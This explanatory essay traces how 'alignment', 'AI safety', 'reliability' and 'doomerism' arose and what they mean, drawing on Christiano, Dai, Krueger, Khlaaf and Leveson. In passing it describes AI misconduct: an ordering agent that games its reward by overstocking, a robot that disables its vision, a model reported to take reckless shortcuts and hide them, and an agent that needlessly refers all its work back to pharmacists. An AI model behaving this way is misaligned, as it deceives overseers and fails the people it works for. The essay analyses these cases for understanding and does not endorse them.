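# Alignment, safety, reliability engineering and doomerism: what the words mean in public debate about AI

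## Where the four words came from and what each means

The words alignment, safety, reliability and doomerism have different origins, though politicians, journalists and researchers often use them interchangeably when they argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Reliability is an engineering term with a numerical definition. Alignment and AI safety developed among researchers who were thinking about machines more capable than people. Doomerism began as slang in arguments about oil.

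Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend it to. The word has two main senses. A system has intent alignment if it is trying to do what a given person or developer wants, and value alignment if it acts in accordance with someone's values, including when nobody has given it an instruction. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has written a short history of these terms, illustrates the difference in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* with a translation app. Intent alignment is enough for an app that translates when its users ask it to. An agent that guesses what its user would like next and does it unprompted needs a much closer match to the user's values, which Krueger thinks could be a lot harder to get right.

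AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Some people use the phrase for all harms, including a chatbot's bad medical advice. Others use it mainly for catastrophes, especially existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. If T is the time until the first failure, the reliability at time t is R(t) = P(T > t). Reliability engineering developed into a discipline in the 1950s, largely around American military electronics. A related term, robustness, means how well performance holds when conditions differ from those tested.

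A doomer is someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the label is usually hostile. Doomerism is the outlook others attribute to doomers.

### One hospital agent, several ways to go wrong

Suppose a hospital has an AI agent order its medicines. An agent is a program that takes many steps on its own instead of answering one question at a time. This one reads stock levels and prescriptions, picks suppliers and places orders. The pharmacists want the right drugs on the wards on time.

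Suppose the agent does work towards that, but is bad at it. It confuses two products with similar names, or misreads a supplier's new catalogue. This agent is aligned, in the intent sense, but unreliable. A small error rate is enough to cause trouble. If one order in a thousand goes wrong, independently of the others, and the agent places 200 orders a day, the chance of a faultless day is 0.999^200, or about 82%. The chance of a faultless week is about 25%. An engineer can calculate these odds and improve them without asking what the agent is trying to do.

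Now suppose the hospital trained the agent by scoring it on how seldom a shelf stood empty. The agent learns to order far too much of everything, and it does so every week without fail. Expired drugs fill the storeroom, and the money for an expensive cancer medicine runs out. An engineer who took "no empty shelf" as the specified function would measure near-perfect reliability, while the pharmacists would say the agent had never done its job. The agent is reliable but misaligned, and better testing against the same specification would only confirm its reliability.

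The agent can also be aligned with its owner and harm somebody else. Suppose a shortage is coming and the hospital's managers want their own shelves full, so the agent buys the region's whole stock of an antibiotic, and patients in the next town go without. Nothing broke down, and the agent read its instructions correctly. Whether this counts as a safety failure depends on how broadly one defines safety. People who work on nuclear weapons safety do not normally count a deliberate, authorised launch as a safety failure.

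Finally, the agent might send every order back to the pharmacists and ask them to place it by hand. As long as they do, nobody is harmed. The agent is safe in a narrow sense but useless, and no engineer would call it reliable, because it never performs its function.

The word "doomer" classifies people by what they expect of AI, so it doesn't apply to any of these agents or to whether the antibiotics arrive. A pharmacist's colleagues might call her a doomer if she said that systems like this one, but far more capable and in charge of far more than a storeroom, might one day kill everybody.

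### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The idea of alignment is older than the name. In 2001, the few people who discussed it usually called it "Friendly AI". *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short article published on Ray Kurzweil's website on 3 May, described a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Six weeks later, the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). It defined the term as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

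Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to cover a goal, a research programme and a fear about extinction, before these had separate names. He defined friendliness by outward behaviour and said he did not mean a copy of human friendship instincts. He wanted the AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intent, which is roughly intent alignment. He also wanted a "truly perfect" Friendly AI to do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was, which goes well beyond intent alignment to value alignment. His examples ranged from an AI that directs a city's traffic to one that runs all the matter in a solar system, and he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake.

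"Value alignment" displaced it in the middle of the 2010s. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had used the phrase in a 2002 conference paper, but few people noticed. Stuart Russell's use of it caught on. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote a comment for the online magazine Edge in 2014, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford quoted at length. He argued that a capable system picks the actions with the best expected result according to a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. A human presumably writes that function, and it may not match what people value, which is itself hard to pin down. If the function depends on only some of the variables in the world, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. Russell proposed changing the field's goal from intelligence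 as such to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this with fusion research, in which containment is part of the subject.

In another piece for Edge, Russell sketched how a machine might learn human values. A domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers something about when people want coffee. With an English owner, it learns about tea. The robot learns to help people get what they want, without coming to want coffee or tea itself. The method is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it infers people's aims from their behaviour.

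Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people invented the term "alignment" to pick out the hard technical problem in preventing an AI catastrophe, which is how to make a system that people can hand things over to without it acting against them. Russell's comment partly supports this. He did worry about highly capable decision makers having an irreversible effect on humanity. But he also wrote that the value alignment problem would need solving "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems that operate in the human environment", and the coffee robot poses little threat to the species. So from the beginning, people used the word for problems with household robots as well as for existential risks.

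An early objection came on LessWrong, the forum where many of Yudkowsky's readers gathered. *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* tried out an alternative to Russell's phrase there, and a commenter replied that human beings do not have values provably aligned with one another's, so no AI could be aligned with two people who disagree. This is a real difficulty for value alignment, but less of one for intent alignment, which specifies one person or developer to align with. Over the next few years people dropped "value" and "AI alignment" became the usual term, though they already disagreed over whether it meant the whole field or only the question of what a system is trying to do. By 2018 the field had an Alignment Forum.

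The word "alignment" then moved into product work. Krueger dates the change to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to start a list of translations, such as "strawberry" beside "fraise", and let the model continue it. The model could translate but did not tend to do so on request. Alignment techniques gave it that tendency, and in Krueger's view they made the model usable without clever prompting.

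Researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean, more or less, getting language models to do what we want. Krueger objects that this differs from getting them to *want* to do what we want, since a model can fail because it does not know how. In the hospital example, an agent would count as "aligned" in the product sense only if it both aimed at the right orders and got them right, so this sense of alignment includes a good deal of reliability. Krueger was a participant with a stake in the older meaning, and his is one person's account of when the usage changed. It is still plausible that the meaning shifted, as he describes, because a word for a speculative problem became useful to people with a product to finish.

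### "AI safety" widens and narrows again

Krueger says "AI safety" became the name of a field around 2015. He thinks people worried about extinction chose the name to gain respectability, because it also covered work such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing and so made their concern look like ordinary engineering.

The phrase itself was in use before 2015. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the Singularity Institute had overlooked the importance of the political process "in creating safe AI". He treated safety as partly a matter of government, while "Friendly AI" was the technical term. This does not refute Krueger, whose date of 2015 refers to what a community called itself.

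*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a good primary source on the broadening. It is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. It notes that people often used "AI safety" in public discussions to mean reducing the risk of such accidents. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that could go wrong in five ways. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. It might throw away people's belongings because asking about each one takes too long, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might also be dangerous on a factory floor.

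The first two problems come from a wrong objective, and today many people would file them under alignment. The last is a robustness problem. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues put all five under safety. They also deliberately set extreme scenarios aside, writing that one need not invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents productively and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. This fits Krueger's account of a broadening, although the reason they gave was clarity, and the wish for legitimacy is Krueger's inference about motives. Their "AI safety" was still much narrower than all the harm AI might do, because they treated privacy, security and fairness as important work of a different kind.

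The broad term "AI safety" made it harder for people concerned about extinction to describe their work. One solution was to use "alignment" instead. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" was now more popular and more specific. Another solution was a new term, "existential safety" (or "x-safety"), for work aimed only at existential risk from AI. Critch and Krueger (2020) devoted a section of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* to how this differs from safety. They held that the AI systems of that time were too limited to pose existential risks but did raise safety problems, such as the danger that autonomous vehicles pose to individual lives. Solutions to those problems might or might not carry over to stronger systems, and if they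 didn't, people could end up with a false sense of security. Even problems that nobody would call safety, such as fairness and accountability, might become matters of existential safety once AI had enough influence over the world.

Krueger now says that he and others pushed the term "existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety". The 2020 paper he wrote with Critch has a milder tone. They wrote that most work relevant to existential safety also bears on smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain the work in terms of those problems. They called the overlap "a feature, not a bug" and hoped it would lead to collaboration. They were therefore already distinguishing existential safety from smaller problems in 2020, but much of the complaint about dilution seems to have come later or gone unpublished.

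*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still uses "AI safety" in a narrow sense, for a field that focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It lists reliability as one of the field's topics, along with error tolerance, value specification and superintelligence, and says that all of them could count as instances of one directive, "Do What I Mean". Someone who learned the words from that passage would see little reason to distinguish them.

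The narrow sense has since gained ground. In a December 2023 talk to fellow researchers, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) discussed what follows "when safety means existential safety", which implies that the word could also have a wider sense. In the trade press, TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* uses "AI safety" for the field concerned with long-term and existential risks, and distinguishes it from AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI in use. Krueger agrees that "AI safety" is again shorthand for existential safety, though some official uses remain wider and some institutions now use "security" instead. When he joined the British government's AI institute as a research director, his fellow director Yarin Gal used the term in a sense between the two, calling himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

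Another researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is only one remark, but it fits the rest of the history. Once alignment had become part of making a chatbot work, it sounded like a normal job, while "safety", which had been introduced as the respectable word, now made people think of extinction.

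### "Doomer", from oil to AI

Barry Popik, who collects early uses of American words, traces "doomer" to the argument over peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon peak and then fall. He considers the word very rare before 2005. On 23 February of that year, a member of a peak-oil message board invited others to rank its best-known posters, "just for a bit of fun", as optimists, moderates or doomers. Optimists expected no effects, moderates expected significant effects that people would survive, and doomers expected the end of the human race.

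The word "doomer" was never purely an insult. That March another member refused to let a friend call himself a doomer, because a man who had written a book and hundreds of posts was a fighter and had not given up. In August somebody posted about being a happy doomer. By September someone had written an Urban Dictionary entry accusing doomers of a faith-based belief in human helplessness. In 2007 the writer Richard Heinberg reported that bloggers used "doomers", as opposed to "techno-fixers", for people who saw no hope of preserving modern civilisation in any recognisable form.

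"Doomerism" appeared soon after. In *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, an essay with a copyright date of 2006, Hemenway (2010) observed that many in the peak-oil community "chafe at the label". After he suggested in an article that the end of cheap oil might bring only unemployment and hardship, hundreds of people wrote to call him a naïve optimist. He attributed their certainty to culture, arguing that Western societies have told apocalyptic stories for over two thousand years and turn to them in anxious times. He added that the doomers might be right this time, a caveat that critics do not always include when they explain a belief by its believers' psychology.

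The word "doomer" spread from debates about oil to debates about climate change, where it often means a fatalist who thinks disaster is certain and effort is pointless. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explanatory page for newcomers to the AI debate, says that few people are this fatalistic about AI. Most people called AI doomers are trying to prevent the disaster they predict.

The date when "doomer" entered the AI debate is less certain. One firm early example is from 13 March 2023, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 33% and compared this with other estimates: 10 to 20% for the researcher Paul Christiano, about 30% for the average person working in alignment, and over 90% for Yudkowsky. Alexander's choice of title assumed that readers knew the word, so people must already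 have been using it in the AI sense, presumably in 2022, but no dated example from that year confirms this. Alexander was himself worried about AI, and he treated being a "doomer" as a matter of degree, much as people on the oil forum had.

Hostile use in the press soon followed. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* evidently dates from the same spring, since it treats a New York Times essay of March 2023 as recent. It presents "AI Doomerism" as a media panic that was driving the public discussion of AI towards madness. People who worried about AI began to distance themselves from the word. In *Nobody's on the ball on AI alignment*, a writer who considered alignment research badly off track still denied being "an Eliezer-style doomer" and called the problem solvable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *some reasons to not say doomer*, objects to the term because a label that becomes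 part of someone's identity makes clear thinking harder. Some critics defended using it as the least bad option. When they said "AI safety", people told them that the phrase now belonged to a different group with a different programme, and those who worried about AI had not agreed on any other name for themselves. The confusion over "safety" therefore probably helped "doomer" spread.

Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies the AI safety scene around San Francisco, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. Alexander's title is a partial counterexample, and according to the same article, people do sometimes use the word for themselves. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, called the word "basically a group signifier". In his view, someone who calls another person a doomer is siding with the people who want AI built as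 fast as possible and marking the other person as an opponent of that group.

The wider public learned this vocabulary late. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The people panicking had just discovered that AI experts trade estimates of "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Lawmakers and investors who had never followed the arguments over alignment and safety were asking why anyone would build a technology that might cause one.

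### Four activities, or one?

People who use the four words disagree about whether they stand for four activities, one activity with four names, or something in between. Many who work on existential risk treat alignment as one part of safety. System safety engineers, who study the hazards of whole systems such as aircraft, hold that alignment is not safety. A third group thinks all of this is ordinary reliability engineering. Others want "AI safety" to cover every harm that AI does, including harm to workers and minorities as much as harm to the human species, and some critics consider the entire vocabulary a politer name for doomerism.

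## The view that alignment is only one part of safety

Many researchers who work on preventing an AI catastrophe want to keep the word "alignment" narrow, so that they can call a system aligned and still call it unsafe. They usually start from the definition Paul Christiano gave in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), when he worked at OpenAI. He called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do".

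Christiano had called this "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but changed the name after some people objected to it. The scope changed slightly too. Control covers every way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, including shutting it in a secure box. Alignment means avoiding the difference in the first place, so it is one approach to a larger problem. In a talk on the state of the research, Christiano also placed alignment within "the broader project of making AI go well". By the time he appeared on the podcast AXRP in 2021, he was using the more specific name "intent alignment". His typical bad case there was an AI that wants paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

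Rohin Shah, who started a newsletter on alignment research in 2018, gave a good argument for drawing the line there in a comment on Christiano's essay. He split the task of building an AI that does what people want into motivation, which is whether the system tries to do it, and competence, which is whether it succeeds. He wrote that a well-motivated system could still make mistakes, but that these seemed much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He could also imagine one person sincerely trying to help another, but not anyone working out the best possible behaviour for achieving his goals. Shah conceded that the split was informal and that few people had worked on it.

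### What the narrow meaning separates

Christiano illustrates trying without succeeding with a shopping trip. An assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because he reads "what H wants" *de dicto*, meaning that the assistant aims at whatever H wants, rather than *de re*, meaning that it aims at the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask H first, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be, and it might misjudge that too. It could even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching it more about H would make it a better assistant but, in Christiano's sense, no more aligned.

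He admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise". Nobody has a settled way to say what a machine's motive is. Developers cannot assume that it is the objective they trained the system on. Evolution, for example, optimised people for reproductive fitness, but people do not try to maximise it. He found "what H wants" even harder to define.

Intent alignment is enough for Krueger's translation app, but value alignment matters more as machines act with less prompting. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger complains that many researchers who call a model "pretty aligned" mean only its intent. He expects agents that act unprompted to become more common because they are more powerful, even if they aren't trustworthy. Some researchers accept the more modest target, including the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that alignment "is not about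 loving humanity; it’s about robust reasonable compliance".

A system may also be aligned without anybody being able to tell. Krueger calls this the assurance problem, where assurance means justified grounds for believing that a system has a claimed property. He thinks it could be much harder to solve than alignment. Developers train a model by trial and error, much as one trains a dog with treats, rather than programming its goals, and they cannot easily see what goals it has learned.

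Suppose a shop has two new cashiers, one honest and one a thief who knows where the camera is. After a week under the camera, both tills balance. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a cashier is honest after a clean week are the prior odds multiplied by P(clean week | honest) / P(clean week | thief). If a careful thief is as likely to have a clean week as an honest cashier, that ratio is 1 and the owner has learned nothing about which cashier is honest. Another month under the same camera would not help, so the owner needs a different sort of evidence.

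*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda that Krueger co-wrote, treats several things as assurance, including tests of behaviour, scientific understanding of the system, explanations of its internal processing, and the developer's adherence to responsible practices. Krueger thinks companies do not have enough of any of these. He writes that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them.

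Alignment is also a matter of degree. Krueger says that no AI has ever been perfectly aligned, so the question is how aligned is enough, and that nobody knows. The answer must depend partly on the job. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut once in 10,000 tasks may be good enough for drafting emails, but a bank that gives it a million payments a day should expect about a hundred such shortcuts daily. Success with today's models also doesn't guarantee success with later ones, which is the problem of superalignment. AI companies plan to have AI build smarter AI, and the result could work so differently that neither the training methods nor the tests carry over.

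Finally, a system has to be aligned with somebody. Anwar and colleagues stipulate that they mean the developer, and note that a developer who wanted a dangerous system could use alignment to get one. If a lender trains an agent to talk poor customers into loans they can't repay, and the agent tries hard to do it, the agent is aligned by this definition. Krueger has the same worry on a larger scale, about AIs that serve companies interested only in profit, or a group staging a coup. According to *Alignment is not all you need*, competitive pressure to be first might also stop developers from properly applying a solution to alignment even once they had one. In his 2023 talk, Krueger said this could be expected on economic grounds, because safety is expensive and a common good, so nobody has enough incentive to pay for it.

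Anwar and colleagues call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to "unplanned, undesirable harms", a definition they take from the system safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It covers how people deploy and use the system as well as its technical properties. On these definitions, alignment is more a means to safety than a part of it, and an unreliable means. The lender's agent is aligned, and because the definition of safety leaves out intentional harm, its predatory loans are not a safety failure either. People who object to the loans therefore need a term other than "misaligned" or "unsafe".

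### Whether every confusion makes things look better

Krueger ends his essay with a list of confusions about "alignment" and says that all of them make the situation seem better than it is. This is convincing for the confusions he lists. Someone who takes "aligned" to mean proven, good enough, or good for everyone will worry less than the evidence warrants.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano discussed a 10% risk and warned that it covered only one of the risks from AI, the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want but the AI they build isn't even trying to. Anyone who quoted the 10% as his estimate of the total danger from AI would have understated his estimate.

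Krueger's closing list leaves out the difference between trying and succeeding, which he mentions earlier in the essay, and confusing the two can easily make things look worse than they are. In one online discussion of these terms, a commenter called an image generator misaligned because it drew a hand with the wrong number of fingers, when it was just bad at drawing hands. "Misaligned" also describes a machine that works against its owner, so a reader could take a drawing error for a sign of bad intentions. Professionals also have trouble separating the two. According to Anwar and colleagues, one basic flaw of benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, is that they cannot distinguish an alignment failure from a capability failure.

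Whether the mistake makes a model's motives look better or worse seems to depend on what people are reporting. They look better than anyone has shown them to be when a company counts every gain in competence as a gain in alignment, and worse when a critic labels a chatbot's blunders "misalignment". Krueger's list fits announcements of good news about AI, which is probably where he found most of his examples, but it doesn't hold for every use of the word.

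### A developer calls its model aligned

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes it as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin" on essentially every dimension the company could measure (reproduced in a reader's *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*). Anthropic believed that the model had no significant coherent misaligned goals, and that its character in typical conversations closely followed the goals in the company's constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave. But Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview probably posed more alignment-related risk than any model it had released before.

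In the first statement, Anthropic said it had found the new model better aligned than the old ones, which leaves open whether it was aligned enough. Anthropic also wrote the document it used as the standard, so the model was aligned with its developer's wishes, which other people may not share. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the first half of the card's alignment assessment, lists pilot use, an automated audit of behaviour, external testing and case studies on matters such as honesty and destructive actions. This is good evidence of how the model acted in the situations people put it in, but less direct evidence of what it was trying to do, which Anthropic stated as a belief.

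The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes another passage, in which Anthropic reported "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" but also some rare incidents that it found quite concerning. In most of them, the model had taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task that a user had set. In Christiano's terms, if the model knew that the user would object, it was not trying to do what the user wanted. Otherwise, it resembles the assistant who bought apples, but with worse judgement. In rare cases earlier versions seemed to hide what they had done, which suggests that they knew the user would object.

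Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the card, largely explains how the best-aligned model can also be the riskiest. It describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any earlier model, better at working around restrictions, and used more autonomously. The expected harm is roughly the rate of misbehaviour times the number of tasks times the damage done each time. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as many tasks, it will cause five times as many incidents, and each may do more damage. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic revised it to clarify that some passages concerned failures similar to those it had already identified in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks", so the company was not claiming to have solved superalignment.

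Assurance caused the most trouble later in the year. In the card for two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) rated alignment risk "very low". In September, in the card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low". It attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic was reporting that it could vouch for less than it had thought, but someone who read only that alignment risk had gone up might conclude that the new models had worse goals. That would be another confusion that makes things look worse. The change also counts in Krueger's favour, because for some months the company had expressed more confidence than it later thought justified.

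### The case for the broad meaning

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objects that "alignment" referred to a much larger problem before Christiano narrowed it. His main evidence is a page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about AI. The page defined "AI alignment" as the "overarching research topic" of how to develop sufficiently advanced machines so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. It even included forecasts of how fast an AI might gain in capability. Dai also cites a funding call in *AI alignment topics*, where Christiano used the term to mean building AI systems "which robustly advance human interests".

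Dai's more important objection, made in the comments on Christiano's 2018 essay, was that the narrow definition moves crucial problems into "competence" and implies that they matter less. His examples involve AIs that sincerely want to help. Such an AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. It might offer them pleasures that are hard to resist, like a more powerful version of video game addiction. It might respond to requests for moral advice with arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. All of these AIs are intent-aligned, but any of them could ruin what people value. Dai said that even when everyone knew he was using "alignment" in Christiano's sense, he felt he was implicitly accepting Christiano's priorities.

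Christiano conceded part of this. His essay had justified the definition partly by saying that the problems it left out were much less urgent. He now said he shouldn't have written that, because it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities by stealth. He still wanted to keep the problems separate because they are different, and people should be able to argue about which matters more.

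Christiano also asked Dai whether the Arbital definition included making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions lead to better outcomes. Dai thought that it did, at least for predictions where a failure could be catastrophic. Christiano saw this as nearly a refutation, because he considered a definition that doesn't distinguish alignment from capability a "non-starter".

Christiano and Dai also argued about the term's history. Christiano pointed to an early MIRI text that called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". He thought this was practically equivalent to his own definition. Dai disagreed. If a person is mistaken about his own values and asks for something harmful, an AI that tries to do it is aligned in Christiano's sense but is not pursuing a beneficial goal.

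The argument started again in February 2023, when Krueger posted a note on the Alignment Forum asking people to keep "alignment" for intent alignment. He thought that using the word for all of existential safety suggested that intent alignment was the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Dai replied that people should go back to the original definition, given the history and the name of the forum. Christiano called that definition "absurdly broad" because it would include all AI ethics research that helped and all capabilities research that made good outcomes more likely. He said that people who used the word that way could not complain when it came to mean anything.

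Christiano had first believed that the Arbital page came after his own usage, but in this thread he accepted that it was earlier. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* also dates Yudkowsky's adoption of the term to 2015, a year before Christiano used it. Dai therefore seems to be right that the broad use is older than Christiano's narrow one. It is less clear that the broad use was ever the agreed meaning. A commenter giving MIRI's side wrote that Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation as a replacement for "Friendly AI", that MIRI liked it, and that they only gradually noticed they had understood "Friendly AI" differently. If so, the term had no single original meaning.

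Nate Soares of MIRI, unlike Christiano's camp, treats safety as one part of alignment. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, he says that he cares about "alignment" and that people who call him a safety researcher mistake one part of the problem for the whole. He thinks the word "safety" leads people to imagine that a harmless but useless machine would count as success.

In the 2018 thread, Christiano suggested a compromise that would use "beneficial AI" for the broad problem and "alignment" for the narrow one. Dai thought this was the best choice on the merits if everyone would adopt it, but not everyone did. In a later exchange, Dai said he seemed to have lost the argument for the broad meaning. One reason he gave for having made it was that he had hoped the word would help AI companies remember that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want.

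The broad meaning makes that kind of criticism easy. If "aligned" means good for the world, a critic can say that an obedient, well-tested model isn't aligned because it makes society worse, and the company can't reply by showing how well the model follows instructions. The critic can also fault a research programme for ignoring the problems Dai lists. But almost anyone who improves an AI system can say they are doing alignment, and it is hard to prove them wrong.

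The narrow meaning makes particular claims easier to challenge. A critic can ask what evidence shows that a model is trying to do what its developer wants, and how often it does something else. The drawback is that a company with good answers can fairly call its model "aligned" even if what the company wants from it is bad for other people, and most of the public will take the word to mean far more than Christiano did.

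## The view from system safety engineering that alignment is not safety

System safety engineers constrain a whole system, such as a railway or a missile, so that its hazards do not lead to harm. Some of them think AI researchers have come to use the word "safety" for something else. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues at length that alignment is not safety and should not even count as a subset of it. She wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits a few months after ChatGPT came out and posted it as a preprint in June 2026.

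### A lane change

Khlaaf starts from the definition of a system requirement as a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs or intent. Needs and intentions are subjective human values, so she concludes that value alignment, which requires a system to match such values, is one type of system requirement. The pharmacists' demand that the right drugs reach the wards on time is another.

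Engineers of critical systems use "safety" to mean preventing a system from harming its surroundings, usually lives, the natural environment or property. A system can cause harm even when it meets all its requirements. For example, a nuclear reactor that generates exactly the power its owners ordered also produces radioactive waste. Engineers therefore ask how the system could harm people when it works as intended as well as when it breaks, and then add safety functions that make the harm rarer or less severe.

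A developer that treats alignment as safety can call its system safe once it has shown that the system does what the developer intended. Khlaaf says this has allowed developers to "abdicate safety", because nobody has to ask whether the intention was harmful or what else happens when the system carries it out. She writes about value alignment, but the complaint fits intent alignment best. The hospital agent that bought up a region's antibiotics did just what its managers wanted. A safety engineer would have asked how it could affect patients in the next town before anyone switched it on.

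Her example is an automated car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car position itself in the appropriate lane for the turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the car has slowed to 10 metres per second and has to move into a lane where another driver is coming up behind at 20. If that driver brakes at a steady rate *a* to match the car's speed, the gap shrinks by (20 − 10)²/2*a* metres. If *a* is 2, the driver needs a gap of 25 metres, ignoring reaction time. If the gap is only 10 metres, the driver has to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car gets into the right lane either way, so it meets the system requirement, but with the shorter gap it violates the safety requirement. If the traffic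 never leaves enough room, the car has to miss the turn its passengers asked for so that no other driver has to brake hard.

Engineers set the limit of 2 metres per second squared by asking who else is on the road and how a lane change could harm them. Refining the system requirement would not have produced this limit, because that requirement reflects the passengers' wish to turn, which has nothing to do with the driver behind.

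The example also shows that Khlaaf's distinction is less clear-cut than she suggests. Somebody chose 2 rather than 3, and somebody decided not to protect drivers who speed. These are value judgements about how much danger and inconvenience a car may impose on others, so a safety requirement expresses people's needs too. It seems to differ from the system requirement mainly in whose needs it covers and how engineers discover them.

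### Accidents in which nothing failed

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose definition of safety Anwar and colleagues borrowed, separates safety from reliability in a similar way. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that a system can have either one without the other.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The craft was supposed to slow its descent with its engines and shut them off when sensors in its legs detected the ground. It sent no data during its descent, but the investigators' most probable explanation is that the jolt of the legs unfolding, far above the surface, made the sensors give a brief false signal. The software would have stored that signal, then treated it as a landing and cut the engines when it began checking for touchdown about 40 metres up. If this is right, the legs and the software both did what their specifications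 required, so testing each part against its own specification would not have revealed the problem. Engineers expected the false signal, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements.

A railway signal can be unreliable but safe. Engineers commonly run an electric current through the rails to hold the signal at green. A train on the track short-circuits the current, and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also turns the signal red. A line with bad wiring will stop trains several times a week when the track ahead is clear, but those faults will not cause collisions.

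Improving reliability can also make a system more dangerous. In Leveson's example, engineers strengthen a pressure tank so that it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. Something similar could happen with the hospital's agent. Pharmacists will check its orders if it makes a mistake every day, but they will probably stop checking if it makes one a year, and then that mistake may reach a patient.

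### Rating a hazard

Since an accident can happen without a failure, system safety engineers begin with hazards. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not it does. An automated car that pulls in too close in front of another car creates a hazard, even if the driver behind brakes in time. Engineers work out the risk by combining the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood, often by multiplying a score for each.

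Khlaaf applies this to a language model that produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. She rates the severity as "critical", a category that includes discriminatory harm that may physically or mentally injure several people. She rates the likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

This is an informal illustration, and the range is wide. Engineers use narrower ranges for safety functions such as an automatic shutdown, which they grade by safety integrity level (SIL). *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the range for each level. At SIL 1, the lowest, a shutdown may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. At SIL 4, the highest, it may fail 0.001% to 0.01% of those times.

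Engineers can measure such rates for hardware by running many copies of a part and recording how often they break. The parts fail more or less at random, because they wear out or radiation disturbs them. Software doesn't wear out, and Khlaaf's example of a software failure is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Engineers call this kind of failure systematic, because the error will return whenever the same timing does, until somebody changes the design.

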